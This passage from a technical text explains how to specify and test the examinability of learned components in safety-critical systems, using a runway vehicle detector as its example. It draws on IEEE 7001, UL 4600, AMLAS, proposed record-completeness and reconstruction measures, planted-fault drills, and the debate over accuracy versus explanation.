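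The controller's requirement needs two success rates, one for when there is a vehicle and one for when there isn't, because a single rate could be high even if the display were useless. A controller who sent every aircraft around would always be right in the first case and always wrong in the second.

The number of trials limits the success rate that a test can support. If the true success rate is *r*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *rⁿ*. When *r* is 0.99, this chance falls below 5 percent at 299 trials, so 300 trials without a failure are good evidence of a rate above 99 percent. The calculation assumes independent trials. Twenty controllers doing 15 vehicle trials each would give weaker evidence than 300 controllers doing one each, because an individual tends to repeat the same mistake.

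Incident drills take longer, so the required success rate must be lower. Twenty-two drills with at most one failure support a rate of 80 percent. At one drill a month this would take nearly two years, although several airports with the same detector could pool their results. The investigator's five exercises prove very little, because someone who solved four of them might have a true success rate of only about a third. They are still worth running, because a missing file or an unreadable log would probably show up in the first one.

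The test must also specify the operating conditions. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) separates a requirement from its verification criterion, which defines success, and notes that engineers could make infinitely many observations of a system for any requirement. A developer free to choose which observations to make could run every simulator trial at noon on a dry runway. The contract should therefore fix the share of trials run in wet, dark and foggy conditions.

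The examiners have to accept the test as well. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) counts a claim about a model as verifiable only if its intended audience regards the method of checking it as adequate. An investigator might reasonably reject a replay that the developer ran on its own computers, so the table specifies that the investigator chooses the frames.

Such requirements test people as much as the system, so a developer could fail because the airport had trained its staff badly. The people tested should therefore have the training the contract assumes. They should also be typical of their group, because a display that only exceptional controllers can use is not much use to an airport. To find out whether an explanation tool helps, the tester can repeat some trials without it.

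### Specifying and assessing transparency under IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 defines separate levels of transparency for five groups, and these levels can guide the design of a new system or the assessment of an existing one. Winfield and colleagues illustrate their use in design with nextVac, an invented maker of robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell a model to hospitals and care homes. The company's staff visit these places, talk to cleaners and managers, and then choose a level for each group.

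| Group | Level | What nextVac will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, visible signs of where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
| Certifiers | 3 | Certification against safety standards, a description of how the company validated the robot, and a simulation of it |
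| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes the robot's high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

The company next drafts a product specification and assesses its ethical risks under the British standard BS 8611. It repeats the process until the design is feasible and meets the ethical and transparency needs.

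The specification also explains why it doesn't aim for a higher level. Users don't need to be able to ask the robot "why did you do that?", because it has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Investigators don't need a log of the robot's reasons, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. The maker of the runway detector could not give the same reason for omitting a log, so it would have to aim for level 4 or explain what investigators would use instead.

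The assessor looks for evidence of each feature and reports the level reached for every group. A system can comply with the standard by reaching level 1 for a single group, so Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system is "compliant".

The standard tests only whether a feature is present, so nextVac's log would reach level 3 even if an investigator needed three months to understand it. The airport could use the levels to decide what the developer must supply, and the requirements in the earlier table to check whether that is enough.

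### The place of these requirements in a safety case

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless cars. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it prescribes the topics that a safety case must address and covers the reliability of the hardware and software needed for machine learning. Developers may combine it with other standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), for instance, treats it as complementary to ISO 5083.

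A developer could include the investigator's requirement in such a safety case as a claim, with the results of the replay and the five exercises as evidence. An outsider might still not have checked those results. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes an assessor who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess its technical substance. The developer does not have to disclose the technical content to the public or any third party, so an airport that wants to see the exercise results needs a separate clause in its contract.

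AMLAS, the six-stage method from York, shows how to turn a general safety need into numbers. In the road-sign example of Paterson and colleagues, the car must recognise stop signs early enough to stop. The engineers consider how often a careful human driver would miss one, how many frames the camera supplies and how far the car takes to brake. They arrive at three requirements:

- The detector finds a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of frames taken within 80 metres of it.
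- The chance of reporting a stop sign that isn't there is below 1 percent in each frame.
- The reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

They then translate these into a standard measure of detection accuracy and require the model to score at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and sign damage.

These requirements all concern how well the detector works. Under AMLAS, the model should have at least performance and robustness requirements, so a developer could complete all six stages without asking whether anyone can examine a wrong output. The controller's requirement would fit better in the safety case for the whole tower system, because it depends on the screen, the radar and the controller's training as well as the model.

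The investigator's requirement fits in the final stage, deployment. In the road-sign example, the car's small computer needs a "lightweight" software library that stores the model's parameters less precisely. Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware because this change may reduce performance. The change also means that an investigator given the development version would replay a slightly different model, so the table specifies the model as installed.

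Other teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment recommendations, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. Paterson and colleagues still regard the precise definition of safety measures for learned components as an open question. Requirements for examining outputs have been used in practice much less than AMLAS.

### Two proposed measures of a record

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a measure called evidence completeness for software agents that defend computer networks. It is the share of required items that are available when an incident occurs:

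EC = required items available / required items

The default pass mark is 0.95. The required items include the original alert, the commands executed, and the versions of the model and policy. Kang and colleagues also propose measuring how long a qualified person takes to override the agent.

In one of Kang and colleagues' two scenarios, an agent mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers depend on. The record, override and rollback all pass, but the agent fails because nobody had told it about the transfer, which put its action outside the conditions in which it was allowed to act. Kang and colleagues worked through both scenarios on paper and present the results as illustrations, without data from a working security centre.

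Scoring a record by the share of required items it contains gives every item the same weight. If the runway record had 20 required items and only the parameter file was missing, it would score 0.95 and pass, although nobody could replay the alarm. The airport should list the items that are essential to an examination and fail any record that lacks one.

The second measure tests whether a person can use the record. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, presents AAM/5C, a model for company computer systems in which software agents act by themselves. A tester draws a random sample of the agents' actions and gives the record of each to an operator who did not follow the incident. From the record alone, the operator must answer three questions:

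1. Why did the agent start the action?
2. Which options did it discard?
3. Which policy authorised the action?

The system passes if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of actions that operators reconstruct unambiguously is above 85 percent. Goujon uses the Wilson interval, whose lower end is n / (n + 3.84) when operators reconstruct all *n* actions. The test therefore needs at least 22 actions, even with a perfect score. With 50 actions, the system passes if operators fail on at most two.

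The test rightly uses an operator who was not present at the incident, because people who were present can fill gaps in the record from memory. Goujon also fixes the measure, the target and the sample size before the test, so nobody can adjust them to suit the result. But the book is a conceptual preprint and reports no measurements. The test also doesn't establish that the reconstructed answer is true, because the record includes the agent's written reasoning, and an operator could repeat a false reason from it without ambiguity.

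Both proposals come from computing and security, where the record may contain nearly everything that happened. A physical system would need more:

- **What was really there.** The detector's log shows a score of 0.55, but only the camera picture, the radar or a witness can show that a fire truck was on the runway.
- **Evidence that disappears.** A puddle dries within hours, so somebody has to photograph it.
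- **What people saw and did.** The tower's recordings have to be part of the required items.
- **Harm that nobody can undo.** Kang and colleagues rely partly on rehearsed rollbacks, which can restore a server but can't reverse a collision.

In the runway example, the operator's three questions might be what was on the runway, what the detector reported, and what the controller did as a result.

### Drills with planted faults

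In a planted-fault drill, a tester inserts a known error into a copy of the system or its records, and the examiners must find it within their time limit. An incident team might get a detector whose threshold has changed from 0.7 to 0.8 without a new version number. An investigator might get a model trained without any pictures of vehicles in snow. For controllers, the tester could freeze the camera picture in a simulator.

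Some drills should contain no fault, or the examiners will come to expect one every time. The score should also count wrong diagnoses, since a team that blames the model when the cause is a smeared lens may not clean the lens. Whoever plants the faults should not work for the developer. The National Academies similarly recommend that the team verifying a learned component be separate from the teams that specify and build it.

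The National Academies also describe mutation tests, which change irrelevant inputs to reveal shortcuts such as relying on the snow in the bear pictures. These tests are useful preparation for a drill, but they test the model rather than the people.

Results for whole incident teams working on safety-critical learned components are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on individual examiners and tools. The biased models that misled clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were effectively planted faults, as were the network faults in Baguer and colleagues' experiments. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers. The explanation methods could reveal that a classifier relied on the background, but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples. Participants relied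 mainly on the model's predictions and failed to identify defective models from the heat maps.

These results are a reason to run drills before trusting an explanation tool, though they don't predict how an airport team would do. Drills are also limited because people can plant only the faults they have thought of. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that turned out, once deployed, to have a hazard its designers had not identified. It could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The airport should therefore add each real incident to its drills.

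### How much examination is proportionate?

The amount of testing a system needs depends on its risk, and six hundred simulator trials would be excessive for a vacuum cleaner. Winfield and colleagues recommend using an ethical risk assessment to choose the levels of transparency, and expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than others.

Kang and colleagues base their requirements on what an agent may do without human involvement. An agent that only advises falls under ordinary AI governance. One that takes reversible actions also needs logging, a way for people to override it, and rehearsed rollbacks. An agent that takes high-impact actions needs independent validation and formal authorisation as well.

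The same detector could have any of these kinds of authority at the runway. It could show a warning, or switch on red lights that stop vehicles at the runway entrance and that a controller could switch off. Or it could itself tell the pilot to go around, and nobody could withdraw that instruction in time.

A component's authority is a poor guide unless the severity of the harm it could cause is also considered. A robot vacuum cleaner acts by itself but can do little harm, whereas the runway detector only advises, yet an error could contribute to hundreds of deaths. Formal authority can also understate a component's real influence, for example when a warning appears too late for the controller to check it.

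An independent check can remove the need to examine each output. Suppose a learned component recommends the dose for an infusion pump, and ordinary code blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. Nobody has to understand each recommendation to prevent a massive overdose. A nurse or a second check must still catch doses that are below the maximum but wrong for the patient. AMLAS allows a similar arrangement, in which a monitor detects when the component fails its safety requirements and the system switches to an alternative.

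The runway has no simple maximum to enforce, so the check would have to be another sensor. If the detector misses 1 percent of vehicles and the ground radar misses 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both miss one vehicle in 2,000. If the radar misses half of the vehicles that the detector misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, they both miss one in 200. The airport therefore has to test the two together in bad weather before it relaxes any requirement. It should also record every disagreement between them, since one of the sensors may be faulty.

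### Is proven accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London would question whether explanations deserve so much effort. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and a plausible theory can be wrong. In such fields, he argues, showing that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works. Insisting on an explainable system could harm patients if that system is less accurate than the alternative.

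This is a good argument against choosing a worse runway detector because its scores are easier to explain. It also supports giving controllers a camera picture instead of an account of the model's reasoning. But average accuracy doesn't explain why a particular failure happened, and it can hide a serious one. Suppose one vehicle in 100 has a strong reflection in the wet runway. The detector could miss 60 percent of those vehicles and 0.4 percent of all others, and still detect 99 percent overall. An airport that knew only the average would have no reason to expect more misses when the runway is wet.

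London's comparison with medicine also allows for investigation. Doctors can use a drug without understanding its mechanism, but regulators still collect reports of bad reactions and look for what the affected patients had in common. The runway investigator did much the same after the detector missed the fire truck. The investigator needed the recorded frames and a copy of the model, but not an explanation of what happened inside the network. The airport could therefore accept an accurate detector whose reasoning nobody can explain and still require the developer to meet the investigator's requirement.
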